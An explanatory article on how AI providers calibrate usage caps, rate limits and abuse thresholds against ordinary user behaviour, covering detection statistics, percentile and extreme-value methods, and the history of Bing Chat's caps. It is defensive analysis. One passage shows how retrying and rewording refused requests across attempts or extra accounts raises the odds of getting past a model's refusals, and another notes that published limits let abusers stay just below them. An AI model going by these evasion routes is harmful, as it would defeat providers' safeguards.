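# Calibrating AI Abuse Limits Against Ordinary User Behavior

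## Usage limits on AI services and the idea of ordinary use

Companies that run AI models over the internet limit how much each customer can use them. Someone chatting with ChatGPT or Claude may be unable to send more messages after a few hours and have to wait until later in the day. A software firm that uses the same models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, gets an error when it sends requests too fast. Some of these limits exist because computing power is scarce, and others are meant to prevent misuse. To set a limit against misuse, a provider often looks at how ordinary customers use the service and puts the limit above most of that use.

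### Terms for use and its limits

A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, such as a question about train times and its answer. A *session* is one continuous conversation or run of requests by a single account, such as an afternoon spent revising a cover letter in one chat window. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are also the unit used for billing. A token is often only part of a word, so a long word like "unhelpfulness" may be several tokens.

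A *cap* is a fixed maximum on turns, length or use, whatever its purpose. Microsoft's announcement *The new Bing & Edge* describes a cap of five turns per session for its search chatbot. A *rate limit* is a cap on requests or tokens per unit of time. OpenAI's developer guide *Rate limits* gives the example of a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, who would reach the limit by sending 20 very short requests, even with nearly all the tokens unused. A *quota* is a cap on total use over a longer period. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, sets a weekly quota for subscribers to its Max plan, in addition to a five-hour limit.

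### Three purposes of a cap

Providers often use one cap for several purposes. OpenAI says its rate limits protect against abuse, give all customers fair access and help manage the load on its servers. The last two purposes both involve sharing scarce computing capacity. Anthropic's *Rate limits* begins by giving both misuse and capacity as reasons for the same limits. According to VentureBeat, when Anthropic announced Claude's weekly quota in 2025, it complained about customers who ran the model around the clock and customers who shared accounts or resold access.

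Usage limits can also be meant to keep a service reliable. Microsoft capped the length of Bing's conversations because very long ones could confuse the underlying model, and its announcement did not mention scarcity or misuse.

Where a usage limit belongs depends on its purpose. A capacity cap belongs where total demand meets supply. An hour of computing costs the same whoever uses it, so the motives of heavy users are irrelevant. The right limit can change when the provider buys more chips or releases a popular model, even if nobody's habits change. OpenAI removed the five-hour limits on ChatGPT Work and on Codex, its coding agent, after releasing the model GPT-5.6. It then restored them for Plus subscribers on August 25, 2026, but left the Pro plan exempt. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Bad news*, the aim was to manage computing resources.

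A reliability cap should be set at the length where the model's answers start to get worse. Engineers can find that length by testing the model, but usage records show only how many people the cap will interrupt.

Providers should set an abuse limit where it best separates abusive accounts from legitimate ones, which requires some knowledge of both groups. A legitimate customer who reaches a capacity cap has used up their share of the service, but if the same customer crosses an abuse limit, the provider wrongly treats them as a suspect.

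How a customer can get past a limit is a fair clue to its purpose. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, subscribers who exhaust their allowance for certain features can buy credits to continue, so those limits are probably not a response to suspected abuse. Anthropic starts some new API customers on lower limits, which it describes as part of its fraud and abuse prevention, and raises them automatically as the customer builds up a history. A limit can also have more than one purpose. Anthropic removes the five-hour limit on its Ultra plan for verified accounts, which suggests that the limit relates to who the user is as well as to capacity, though the company may have other reasons.

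### Volume as a proxy for harm

Counts of turns, requests and tokens are easy to collect, and providers can use them without reading what customers write. But the counts measure harm only indirectly, and how well they measure it depends on the kind of abuse.

Some kinds of abuse require heavy use. In a distillation campaign, a rival covertly copies a model by training another one on a great many of its answers, which produces heavy traffic. Spammers need to send thousands of messages because a single one does little damage. Someone who resells access passes many people's traffic through one account. OpenAI gives the example of an attacker who floods its API with requests to overload it. It also advises developers who build on its models to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their own users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. It suggests that developers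 consider offering automated social media posting and bulk processing only to trusted customers.

The success of retrying refused requests also depends on volume. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of getting past the model's refusal, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1 percent, that chance is about 5 percent for five attempts, 40 percent for 50, and more than 99 percent for 500. A cap on attempts therefore gives some protection, but less than the formula implies, because a determined user learns from each refusal and rewords the request, and because a second account doubles the allowance.

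Other abuse needs only one answer from the model. A person who gets a working recipe for a poison on the first try leaves a record of one turn, which is about as ordinary as use can be. A volume cap could prevent this only by refusing service altogether. Protection has to come from the model's refusals, from filters that examine the content of a conversation, or from rules about who gets access to the model.

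High volume is also an unreliable sign of abuse, since plenty of heavy use is harmless. An organization that has bought $5 of credit from OpenAI can send 5,000 requests a minute to OpenAI's Astra model, and one that has bought $500 can send 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute, subject to monthly spending limits. OpenAI presumably welcomes businesses that run near those rates, but a person typing into a chat window at a hundredth of that speed would look very strange. Whether a rate is suspicious therefore depends on the product and who normally uses it.

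### False positives and detection

A provider sets a usage limit from a *baseline*, the distribution of ordinary use. Suppose a provider counts the turns that each of a million accounts takes in a day. If 99 percent of the accounts take fewer than 80 turns, then 80 is the 99th *percentile* of the baseline. If the provider then flags every account that takes more than 80 turns, 80 is its *threshold*, the value above which the system acts.

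Four more quantities describe how well the threshold works.

- The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate accounts that the threshold flags. Here it is about 1 percent, since nearly all the accounts in the baseline are legitimate.
- The *detection rate* is the share of abusive accounts that the threshold flags. If 50 out of 1,000 abusive accounts take more than 80 turns, it is 5 percent.
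- The *base rate* is the share of all accounts that are abusive. With 1,000 abusive accounts in a million, it is 0.1 percent.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive. If 200 flagged accounts include 20 abusive ones, it is 10 percent.

The same definitions apply when a provider counts sessions or days instead of accounts. Writing *b* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

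precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

A provider can estimate *F* from records of ordinary use before the limit takes effect, and choose a different percentile if too many customers would suffer. The estimate will be roughly right as long as people keep behaving as they did. Those records can't be used to estimate *D*, because it depends on where abusive accounts fall relative to the threshold. The table below keeps the million accounts, the 1,000 abusive ones and the 1 percent false positive rate, and changes only the detection rate.

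| Detection rate | Abusive accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 | 9.0% |
| 50% | 500 | 9,990 | 10,490 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 9,990 | 10,040 | 0.5% |
| 0% | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 | 0% |

The total number of flags barely changes, so a provider that only counts flags could not tell an excellent detector from a useless one. To tell them apart, it has to investigate the flagged accounts and also find the abusive accounts that stayed under the threshold, which is much harder. Banks have the same problem. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002), a review of methods used on card payments, phone calls and computer networks, points out that undetected fraud is recorded as legitimate transactions, and that the extent of this may remain unknown.

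Even in the best row of the table, which matches an example in that review, most flags are false. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, a system that correctly classifies 99 percent of legitimate records and 99 percent of fraudulent ones will be right in only about nine of every 100 flags. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a harsher case, a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two break-ins. A detector that recognized all 20 would still need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, about 2 percent would be genuine. Lowering the detection rate to 70 percent at the stricter setting reduces precision only from 66 to 58 percent, so Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in such systems. An AI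 provider's base rate may be quite different from Axelsson's. Still, a threshold at the 99th percentile is a thousand times looser than one in 100,000, and a provider that suspends every account above it will mostly suspend innocent people unless abuse is common.

### Public caps and secret scores

The threshold discussed so far applies to a simple count, and a provider can publish a limit on a count. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish exact figures for their standard API limits and report the remaining allowance alongside the model's responses. Publishing a limit is fair to legitimate customers, who can plan around it, but it is equally useful to abusers, who can stay just below it. The detection rate then falls toward zero while the false positive rate stays the same.

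The alternative is *anomaly detection*, which flags behavior that differs from the baseline without needing examples of abuse. Typically the system combines several features of an account's behavior into what Bolton and Hand call a suspicion score, and acts when the score is high. The score can be based on comparing a customer with the population or with the customer's own past. For instance, some people keep one card only for gasoline, so even a small jewelry purchase on that card is unusual, though a fixed spending cap would not catch it.

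Operators usually keep such scores secret. Bolton and Hand explain that a detailed public description would show criminals how to evade detection. They add that companies withhold their data and often censor their results, which makes published methods difficult for outsiders to assess. AI services are similarly secretive. OpenAI, for example, makes any unlimited access in its Pro plans subject to "abuse guardrails" but gives no figure for them.

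Reaching a usage cap and receiving a high anomaly score also call for different responses. A cap needs no interpretation, and OpenAI tells Pro subscribers that reaching one does not mean it has restricted their account. It reserves restrictions for misuse, and its terms prohibit sharing credentials, reselling access and extracting data automatically. A high anomaly score is only evidence that something is unusual. According to Bolton and Hand, statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud and should be used to help investigators decide where to look.

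### Earlier uses of the method

Computer security researchers were working on intrusion detection by about 1980. Axelsson describes two early strategies. Signature detection looks for patterns already identified as attacks, while anomaly detection treats whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect. Card issuers came to combine the two. They looked for known signs of theft, such as a sudden run of purchases of small, easily resold electrical goods, and for jumps in a customer's normally steady rate of spending.

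At Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, Twycross and Williamson (2003) applied the same reasoning to a rate limit in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*. They observed that a computer in normal use often contacts no more than about one new machine per second, while a fast-spreading worm tries to contact many more. Their throttle let a computer connect freely to the five machines it had contacted most recently. It queued other connections and released them at a rate of one destination per second. If the queue reached 100, far longer than any they had seen in ordinary use, the throttle blocked all further connection attempts. It stopped the Nimda worm in under a second. Twycross and Williamson delayed excess connections instead of discarding them so that a false positive would cause a legitimate user only a short, often imperceptible wait. The design suited its target unusually well because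 a worm of this type must make many connections to spread quickly.

Websites adopted rate limits as a routine measure. Nottingham and Fielding (2012), in *Additional HTTP Status Codes*, gave them a standard error message, "429 Too Many Requests", which OpenAI and Anthropic still return to customers who exceed their API limits. Website operators can now use tools that calculate the limit from a baseline. The tool in Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* analyzes the previous seven days of traffic to each part of a site and recommends a threshold per session. Cloudflare, which sells network security services, offers these thresholds as a defense against "blatant volumetric abuse" and refers customers who want to keep out abusive bots altogether to its other products.

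## From usage records to a threshold

To base a limit on ordinary use, a provider starts with its logs, which record who sent each request, when, and how long it was. The provider decides whose requests to add together and over what period, then looks at how the totals vary and chooses a rule for setting the threshold. A different choice at any of these stages can easily double or halve the threshold.

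### What to count, and over what period

The natural unit is the account, which works well if each account belongs to one person. A service that doesn't require a login has to use something else, usually the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Addresses are a poor substitute for people because a university may put thousands of students behind one address, and a phone can change address mid-conversation. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran into the second problem in *WildChat*, when they offered free, anonymous access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They sometimes had to relax the rule that every turn must come from the same address in order to piece together about a million conversations.

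*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) uses a later and larger release of the same collection. Hicke and Tomlinson wanted each address to represent one user, so they removed every address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 of 1.8 million addresses, but those accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. Presumably some were shared networks and others were single programs generating many conversations, but counting by address can't distinguish the two.

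Cloudflare sets its recommended limits per session, identified by a login token or cookie, so that an increase in visitors sharing one IP address doesn't trigger them. For pages people visit before logging in, Cloudflare's *New! Rate Limiting analytics and throttling* (2023) suggests combining the IP address with a fingerprint of the visitor's software, which it says often improves accuracy.

Sessions need a definition too. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of household web browsing, starts a new ChatGPT session when more than an hour passes between visits to the same conversation. Using gaps of 30 minutes or five hours instead hardly changed the study's estimate of how often ChatGPT sends people to other websites. A cap on turns per session would be more sensitive to the choice of gap, because someone who returns to a conversation after a two-hour lunch has one long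 session under the five-hour rule and two shorter ones under the one-hour rule.

Providers can also measure business use by organization. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) recorded ChatGPT Enterprise use by organization and week. The total for a firm of 10,000 people is little guide to how much any one of them uses the service, and the study found that early-career workers send many more messages than senior ones. A limit per worker based on the firm's average would therefore mostly restrict junior staff.

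The period over which usage is counted determines which kind of heavy use stands out. A program that sends one message every ten minutes, day and night, looks almost idle in any ten-minute window but sends 144 messages a day. A student who sends 15 messages in the ten minutes before a deadline looks like a heavy user in that window but a light one over the whole day. A provider can test both periods, although each extra test gives legitimate users another chance to be flagged.

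Finally, messages differ greatly in how much work they require. OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reports that business customers at the 95th percentile use 3.5 times as much of its models' output and reasoning per worker as typical customers do, and that the number of messages explains only 36 percent of that gap. A provider worried about covert copying of its model would probably learn more from counting tokens than from counting messages.

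### The shape of ordinary use

Most people use chatbots lightly, and a few use them very heavily. In WildChat, the average conversation has about 2.5 turns, with 59 percent ending after one turn and 3.7 percent going past ten. Message length varies even more. The average user message is 296 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,609, so a few messages must be extremely long. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar public collection, the average is 70 tokens, so an input limit that suited one service could be wrong for the other.

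Older data have the same shape. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) covers about 88,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their chats. It counts each message separately, so its numbers have to be halved to give turns. About 28 percent of the conversations ended after one turn and 65 percent within five, but some went past 350, perhaps because the users never started a new chat. The paper then applies a standard outlier rule, which discards anything below the 25th percentile or above the 75th by more than 1.5 times the distance between them (the interquartile range). The rule removed 8,412 conversations, nearly 10 percent, compared with the 0.7 percent or so it would remove from a bell curve.

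Days of use follow a similar pattern. Most of the Microsoft Bing Copilot users whom Hicke and Tomlinson studied were active on only a few days in six months, but a long tail were active on many. Users active on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each one.

OpenAI has published several studies of ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) followed the consumer product until it had reached about 10 percent of the world's adults. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) puts consumer use in 2025 at about 26 messages per active user per week, compared with 34 at Virginia Tech and about 49 at Cedarville University. These figures are all means, and a provider can't get a 99th percentile from a mean, because the same mean fits both a population of moderate users and a population of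 light users with a few very heavy ones.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) shows the spread more clearly. Workers at the 95th percentile send six times as many messages as the median worker, and 17 times as many coding messages. Usage varies even more among organizations. More than 9,000 had processed over 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's API, and nearly 200 of those had passed a trillion.

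A *log-normal* distribution is a convenient model for data like these. The logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, so people differ by multiples instead of by fixed amounts. For example, an imaginary chatbot's accounts might send a median of 10 messages a day, with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale. Each standard deviation is then a factor of about 2.7, and about two thirds of accounts send between 4 and 27 messages a day. These users are busier than ChatGPT's consumers, but their spread is realistic because the 95th percentile is 5.2 times the median, close to OpenAI's figure of six for workers. The table also shows a case where the median is still 10 but the 95th percentile is 17 times the median, as for coding.

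| Percentile | Messages a day, example chatbot | Messages a day, spread as for coding | Accounts above it, out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 10 | 10 | 5,000,000 |
| 95th | 52 | 170 | 500,000 |
| 99th | 102 | 550 | 100,000 |
| 99.9th | 220 | 2,050 | 10,000 |
| 99.99th | 412 | 6,050 | 1,000 |

So two products with the same typical user can need 99.9th-percentile thresholds that differ by a factor of nine. Engineers often set alarms at three standard deviations above the mean, a point that about 0.13 percent of cases exceed on a bell curve. But for the example chatbot, that point is only 81 messages, and 1.8 percent of accounts exceed it.

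Even the log-normal can underestimate how often very heavy use occurs. Under this model, practically no account on the example chatbot would send 10,000 messages a day, a hundred times the 99th percentile, but OpenAI's largest organizations make jumps of that size fairly often. A provider should check the model against its own heaviest users before relying on it.

### Abuse already in the records

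A baseline should describe legitimate use, but usage logs also include abusive users. In WildChat, at least one of two automated classifiers marked over 10 percent of user turns as toxic, mostly for sexual content. One well-known prompt for getting around the model's rules appeared 3,903 times, from 211 IP addresses. Toxic messages aren't necessarily the kind of abuse a provider cares about, and the service was free and anonymous, so its users may not be typical. Still, a baseline built from the whole log will include some people the limit is supposed to stop.

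Abuse in the baseline raises a percentile threshold. Percentile rules also have a weakness, because they flag a fixed share of baseline accounts no matter how many are abusive. If 1 percent of accounts are abusive, a threshold at the 99.9th percentile of all accounts can catch at most a tenth of the abusive ones.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that when abusive cases generally have higher anomaly scores than ordinary ones, leaving some abusive cases in the baseline makes the test too lenient. It flags fewer legitimate cases than intended and misses more abuse. This happened on all nine datasets tested. The proof doesn't cover abusers who score low, and an attacker could also contaminate the records deliberately.

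Deleting the most extreme records to remove abuse also removes many legitimate heavy users. If the example chatbot's operator discards the top 0.1 percent of accounts and takes the 99.9th percentile of the rest, the threshold drops from 220 messages to 178, and twice as many ordinary accounts exceed it. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people review a limited number of the highest-scoring records, perhaps 50, and removing only those they confirm as abusive. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) similarly excludes banned users from its sample, which removes only the abuse that OpenAI has found.

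### Percentile rules

The simplest rule is to choose a false positive rate and set the threshold at the matching percentile. An operator that will accept flagging one legitimate account in 1,000 on a given day sets the example chatbot's threshold at 220 messages. It should decide beforehand whether to include idle accounts. If half the accounts send nothing that day, including them makes the top 0.1 percent of all accounts the top 0.2 percent of active ones, and the threshold falls to 178.

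Cloudflare's procedure for websites is more careful. For each operation on a site, such as logging in or resetting a password, it groups each session's requests from the past week into ten-minute periods. Customers see the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles and an overall recommendation that allows for variation across all the sessions. Cloudflare advises using the overall recommendation. It says a single percentile may cause false positives because there are so many outliers, which reflect the heavy tail.

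It also rates its confidence in each recommendation and makes none if there is too little traffic. When confidence is low, the customer should start the rule in log mode, which records violations without blocking anyone, and check whether any came from legitimate users. For thresholds that customers choose themselves, Cloudflare's 2023 guide also suggests testing the number on a period with a known attack. A good threshold would have blocked the attackers then and left people alone in normal times. This test gives a rough detection rate as well as a false positive rate, but only for attacks that resemble the one tested.

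A low base rate keeps precision low here too. Suppose that 1,000 of the chatbot's 10 million accounts, or one in 10,000, are abusive, and that 60 percent of these send more than 220 messages a day. (This would be true if their daily messages were also log-normal, with a median of 283 and a log standard deviation of 1.) The threshold then flags 600 abusive accounts and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so its precision is just under 6 percent.

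Lowering the threshold makes this worse. A threshold at the 99th percentile (102 messages) would flag about 100,000 legitimate accounts, and precision couldn't exceed 1 percent even if it caught every abuser. Raising the threshold improves precision but requires knowing the far end of the tail, where a smaller service has very few records.

### Extreme value theory

With 100,000 accounts in the baseline, the 99.99th percentile depends on the ten heaviest users. If one of them goes on vacation, the percentile can shift noticeably. The baseline has no records from which to set a threshold with a false positive rate of one in a million.

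Statisticians developed a method for such cases after the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The Dutch needed to know how high to build their dikes so that waves would almost never go over them, but the records contained few or no waves that high. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, adapted the method to set thresholds for computer systems.

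It relies on a theorem about what happens above a high starting level. For most distributions, the amounts by which values exceed that level follow approximately the same family of curves, the generalized Pareto distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like. The provider fits a curve to the few hundred or few thousand values that it has above the starting level, then follows the curve outward to the threshold it needs:

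z = t + (s/g)((qn/N)^(−g) − 1)

- *z* is the resulting threshold.
- *t* is the starting level, high enough to be in the tail but low enough to leave plenty of data above it.
- *n* is the number of records in the baseline, and *N* is the number of those above *t*.
- *q* is the intended false positive rate, the chance that an ordinary record exceeds *z*.
- *s* is the scale of the fitted curve, which reflects how far values typically go past *t*.
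- *g* is its shape. A positive *g* means a heavy tail, zero means a tail that shrinks exponentially, and a negative *g* means that values have a maximum.

Suppose the chatbot's operator has a baseline of 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 send more than 100 messages a day, and the fit gives *s* = 45 and *g* = 0.2. The operator wants to flag one legitimate account in 10,000, so *q* is 0.0001. Then *qn* is 10, so 10 accounts should be above the threshold. These are 1% of the 1,000 accounts above 100 messages, so *qn*/*N* is 0.01. Raising 0.01 to the power −0.2 gives about 2.51. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 45/0.2, or 225, gives about 340, and adding *t* = 100 gives a threshold of about 440 messages a day.

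Because the example is artificial, we know the correct threshold is 412. A threshold of 440 would flag about 0.8 legitimate accounts in 10,000 instead of one, which is good enough for most purposes. However, the result is sensitive to *g*. With the same *s*, a *g* of 0.1 would give 363 and a *g* of 0.3 would give 547.

*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) explains the trade-off in choosing *t*. If *t* is too high, few values remain and the fit is unstable, but if it is too low, values from outside the tail distort the curve. *A Framework for End-to-End Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Transportation Networks* (2019) follows the advice of Siffer and colleagues to put *t* at the 98th percentile and *q* between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive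 EVT Thresholding* (2026) also fits the top 2 percent and requires at least 30 values. With 30 values and a true *g* of 0.2, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.22, so it would be hard to tell a heavy tail from a light one. With 1,000 values, the standard error would be about 0.04.

In principle the formula works even when *q* is smaller than 1/*n*, which puts the threshold beyond the largest value on record. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) points this out but tests its own thresholds only at one in 100 and one in 1,000. AI services call for particular caution because Siffer and colleagues designed their method for data with a single peak, whose values come independently from one stable distribution. The heaviest users of an AI service may be a different population from the rest, and a curve fitted to people who type a lot can't predict how much a script will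 send. Hicke and Tomlinson found large batches of prompts with identical templates in the later WildChat data, evidently from programs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that heavy users of Codex differ in kind from occasional ones, running large, repeatable jobs in parallel.

A service with 10 million accounts rarely needs the method for its whole population, because 1,000 accounts lie above the 99.99th percentile. The method is more useful for a small group, such as customers on a new business plan.

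### Conformal p-values

Instead of calculating a threshold in advance, a provider can ask how unusual each new case is compared with the baseline. The *conformal p-value* answers this by ranking:

p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The score can be a count of messages or the output of a model that combines many features of an account's behavior. In a baseline of 100,000 accounts, about 34 send 300 or more messages a day. An account that sends 300 therefore has a p-value of 35/100,001, or about 0.00035, and an operator that flags accounts with p-values at or below 0.001 will flag it.

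For a plain count, this is nearly the same as the 99.9th percentile. The added 1s treat the new account as one more member of the group. If the account is ordinary, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 0.1 percent is at most 0.1 percent. This holds for any distribution, so there is no need to fit a curve. The guarantee is especially useful for anomaly scores from machine learning, which have no natural units and otherwise no obvious threshold.

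The argument holds only if the new account is *exchangeable* with the baseline accounts, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. In practice, the baseline has to come from the same product, the same kind of customer and roughly the same time as the accounts the provider tests. The provider also has to train the scoring model on separate data, because a model gives misleadingly low anomaly scores to cases it was trained on. A baseline of people typing into a chat window gives no guarantee about programs calling the API.

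*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out another weakness. The guarantee holds on average over all the baselines a provider might have drawn, but the provider has only one, and its false positive rate may be higher than intended. With 1,000 baseline accounts and an intended rate of 1 percent, the real rate will fall between about 0.7 and 1.3 percent roughly two thirds of the time. With 100,000 accounts and an intended rate of 0.1 percent, the corresponding range is 0.09 to 0.11 percent. The paper offers adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds with high probability for the baseline in use, although these sometimes detect fewer outliers.

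A p-value limits the false positive rate, but an operator testing 10 million accounts at once may care more about precision, the share of flags that are correct. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is one way to control it. It ranks the p-values and accepts the longest list of flags for which the expected number of false ones stays below a chosen share of the list. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure works on average with conformal p-values.

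On the example chatbot, an operator that wanted no more than 10 percent of its flags to be false would flag only about 80 accounts, all sending more than roughly 1,200 messages a day. About 73 of them would be abusive, out of 1,000 abusive accounts in total. The operator would also need a baseline of more than 1.25 million accounts, because the smallest possible p-value with *n* baseline accounts is 1/(*n* + 1). With a baseline of 100,000 accounts, it would probably flag nobody.

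### Minimizing expected cost

None of these methods justifies choosing a false positive rate of 0.1 percent over 1 percent or 0.01 percent. To choose the rate on principle, a provider has to compare the harm of flagging a legitimate account, *C*_FP, with the harm of missing an abusive one, *C*_FN. Let *p* now stand for the base rate, and let *f*0 and *f*1 be the shares of legitimate and abusive accounts with a given number of messages.

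Imagine starting with a very high threshold and lowering it one message at a time. Each step flags a few more accounts. The abusive ones among them number in proportion to *p* times *f*1, and each saves *C*_FN. The legitimate ones number in proportion to (1 − *p*) times *f*0, and each costs *C*_FP. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as the savings exceed the costs, so the best place to stop is where they are equal:

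f1/f0 = C_FP(1 − p) / (C_FN p)

The left side measures how much more common this level of use is among abusers than among legitimate users. When abuse is rare, the right side is large, and the provider should flag only levels of use that are far more typical of abusers. If a missed abuser does great harm, the right side is smaller and the threshold is lower. The rule assumes that *f*1/*f*0 rises with use, as it does on the example chatbot.

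| Cost of a missed abuser, relative to a false flag | Best threshold, messages a day | Legitimate accounts flagged | Abusive accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 836 | 48 | 139 | 74% |
| 10 times | 420 | 930 | 347 | 27% |
| 100 times | 211 | 11,500 | 616 | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 106 | 91,300 | 837 | 0.9% |

An operator that adopts the 99.9th percentile here implicitly treats a missed abuser as nearly 90 times as harmful as a false flag. That weighting, and the low precision that comes with it, may be reasonable if a flag leads only to a closer look, but if a flag means immediate suspension, the operator is giving very little weight to its customers' inconvenience.

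The formula requires much more information than the other methods. Records of ordinary use supply only *f*0. The provider has to estimate *p* and *f*1 from the abuse it has caught, which is likely to be the most conspicuous kind. The costs are partly judgments, since no log records what a wrongly suspended customer would have paid in the future. It makes sense to run the calculation with several plausible values and see how far the threshold moves. In the table, raising the relative cost from 10 times to 1,000 times moves the threshold by a factor of four.

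### Repeated testing

The false positive rates so far are for a single test, but providers test accounts continually. If a legitimate account has a 1 percent chance of crossing a weekly threshold, and each week is independent of the others, its chance of being flagged at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41 percent. A daily threshold at the 99.9th percentile has one-tenth the false positive rate per test, but if days are also independent, it would still flag about 31 percent of legitimate accounts in a year. Running several different tests each week raises these percentages further.

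In practice, weeks are not independent, because the same people are heavy users week after week. Hicke and Tomlinson followed nearly 12,000 Copilot users over six months and found that their habits barely changed, and that frequent users behaved differently from occasional ones from the start. A single job can also last several weeks, so a translator with 200 pages left will probably be busy next week too.

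How much each person's use changes from week to week affects who is flagged more than how many flags there are. If a threshold flags 1 percent of legitimate accounts each week, 100 of those accounts produce an average of 52 flags a year, however the flags are distributed. If weeks are independent, about 41 accounts share the flags, and most of them get only one. If use never changes, a single account gets all 52. In an intermediate case, weekly use is log-normal, and 80 percent of its variance on the log scale comes from lasting differences between people and the rest from weekly variation. About eight accounts then share the flags, with an average of six or seven each.

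Assuming that weeks are independent would greatly overstate how many people are affected and understate how often the same people are affected. It would also mislead anyone who treats repeated flags as mounting evidence of abuse. If weeks were independent, an ordinary account would have a one-in-100-million chance of being flagged in four particular weeks, but this happens routinely to the translator.

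People's use can also grow over time. In a 2026 release, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. On the example chatbot, someone who started at 75 messages a day and followed that average would reach about 112 and cross the 99th percentile without doing anything new.

A provider with a year of logs can apply a proposed threshold to each week and count how many accounts would have crossed it at least once and how many would have crossed it repeatedly. This method doesn't require assuming independence or any particular amount of persistence.

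## Caps on turns, length and rate in practice

Providers seldom explain how they chose a limit. Microsoft gave a partial explanation in February 2023, when it capped conversations with its search chatbot, Bing Chat, and cited its usage records to justify the limit.

### Bing Chat's cap on turns

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers that month without a cap. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, the chatbot could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, and users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. The company then limited everyone to five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft said the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns, and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

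Those two figures give little information about the people the cap interrupted. If Microsoft counted the chatbot's replies as messages, 50 messages are 25 turns, and Microsoft gave no figure for conversations of between 6 and 24 turns. The cap was far below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble. Microsoft may have wanted a wide margin while it worked on the model, but usage records can't show how wide it needed to be.

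Many testers asked for longer chats, and within a week Microsoft raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 chats per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" in which long sessions had confused the model. The company also promised to stop counting ordinary web searches toward the daily chat total. Until then, someone who searched a lot could apparently use up the daily chats without chatting much.

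Microsoft then raised Bing Chat's limits further. Neowin covers two of the increases in *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* and *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10*. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) covers the next two, and Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* covers the last.

| Date | Turns per session | Turns per day |
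|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| Later in February | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| March | 10 | 120 |
| March | 15 | 150 |
| Late March | 20 | 200 |
| June | 30 | 300 |

Both caps rose sixfold in under four months, and Microsoft's account of their purpose changed. When the daily cap was 100, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, said that "you really only run out if you are scraping or something", as Neowin reported. (Scraping is automated collection of a site's content.) In September 2023 he wrote, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously," in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. He added that the cap had become more of a way to throttle bots and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject. Software could have detected a change of subject, but that would have required an extra call to the model and slowed the answers.

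So a cap meant for reliability had become an abuse limit, though not a very good one. The per-session cap was very easy to evade, because a script that reached 30 turns could open a new session and carry on. The daily cap did restrict scrapers, but by the summer people could use Bing Chat without a Microsoft account, which must have made it harder to hold each person to one allowance.

Parakhin's "nobody" is also hard to reconcile with the 1 percent of conversations in February that had 50 or more messages. The first testers may have been unusually curious, or he may have been speaking loosely. We can't tell from the spring records, because conversations had to end at the cap even if users wanted to continue.

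Microsoft dropped the daily cap in January 2024. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024), a Bing executive said the company still watched for "scraping and other inauthentic behavior". Microsoft had evidently decided it could look for bots without limiting every user to 300 a day.

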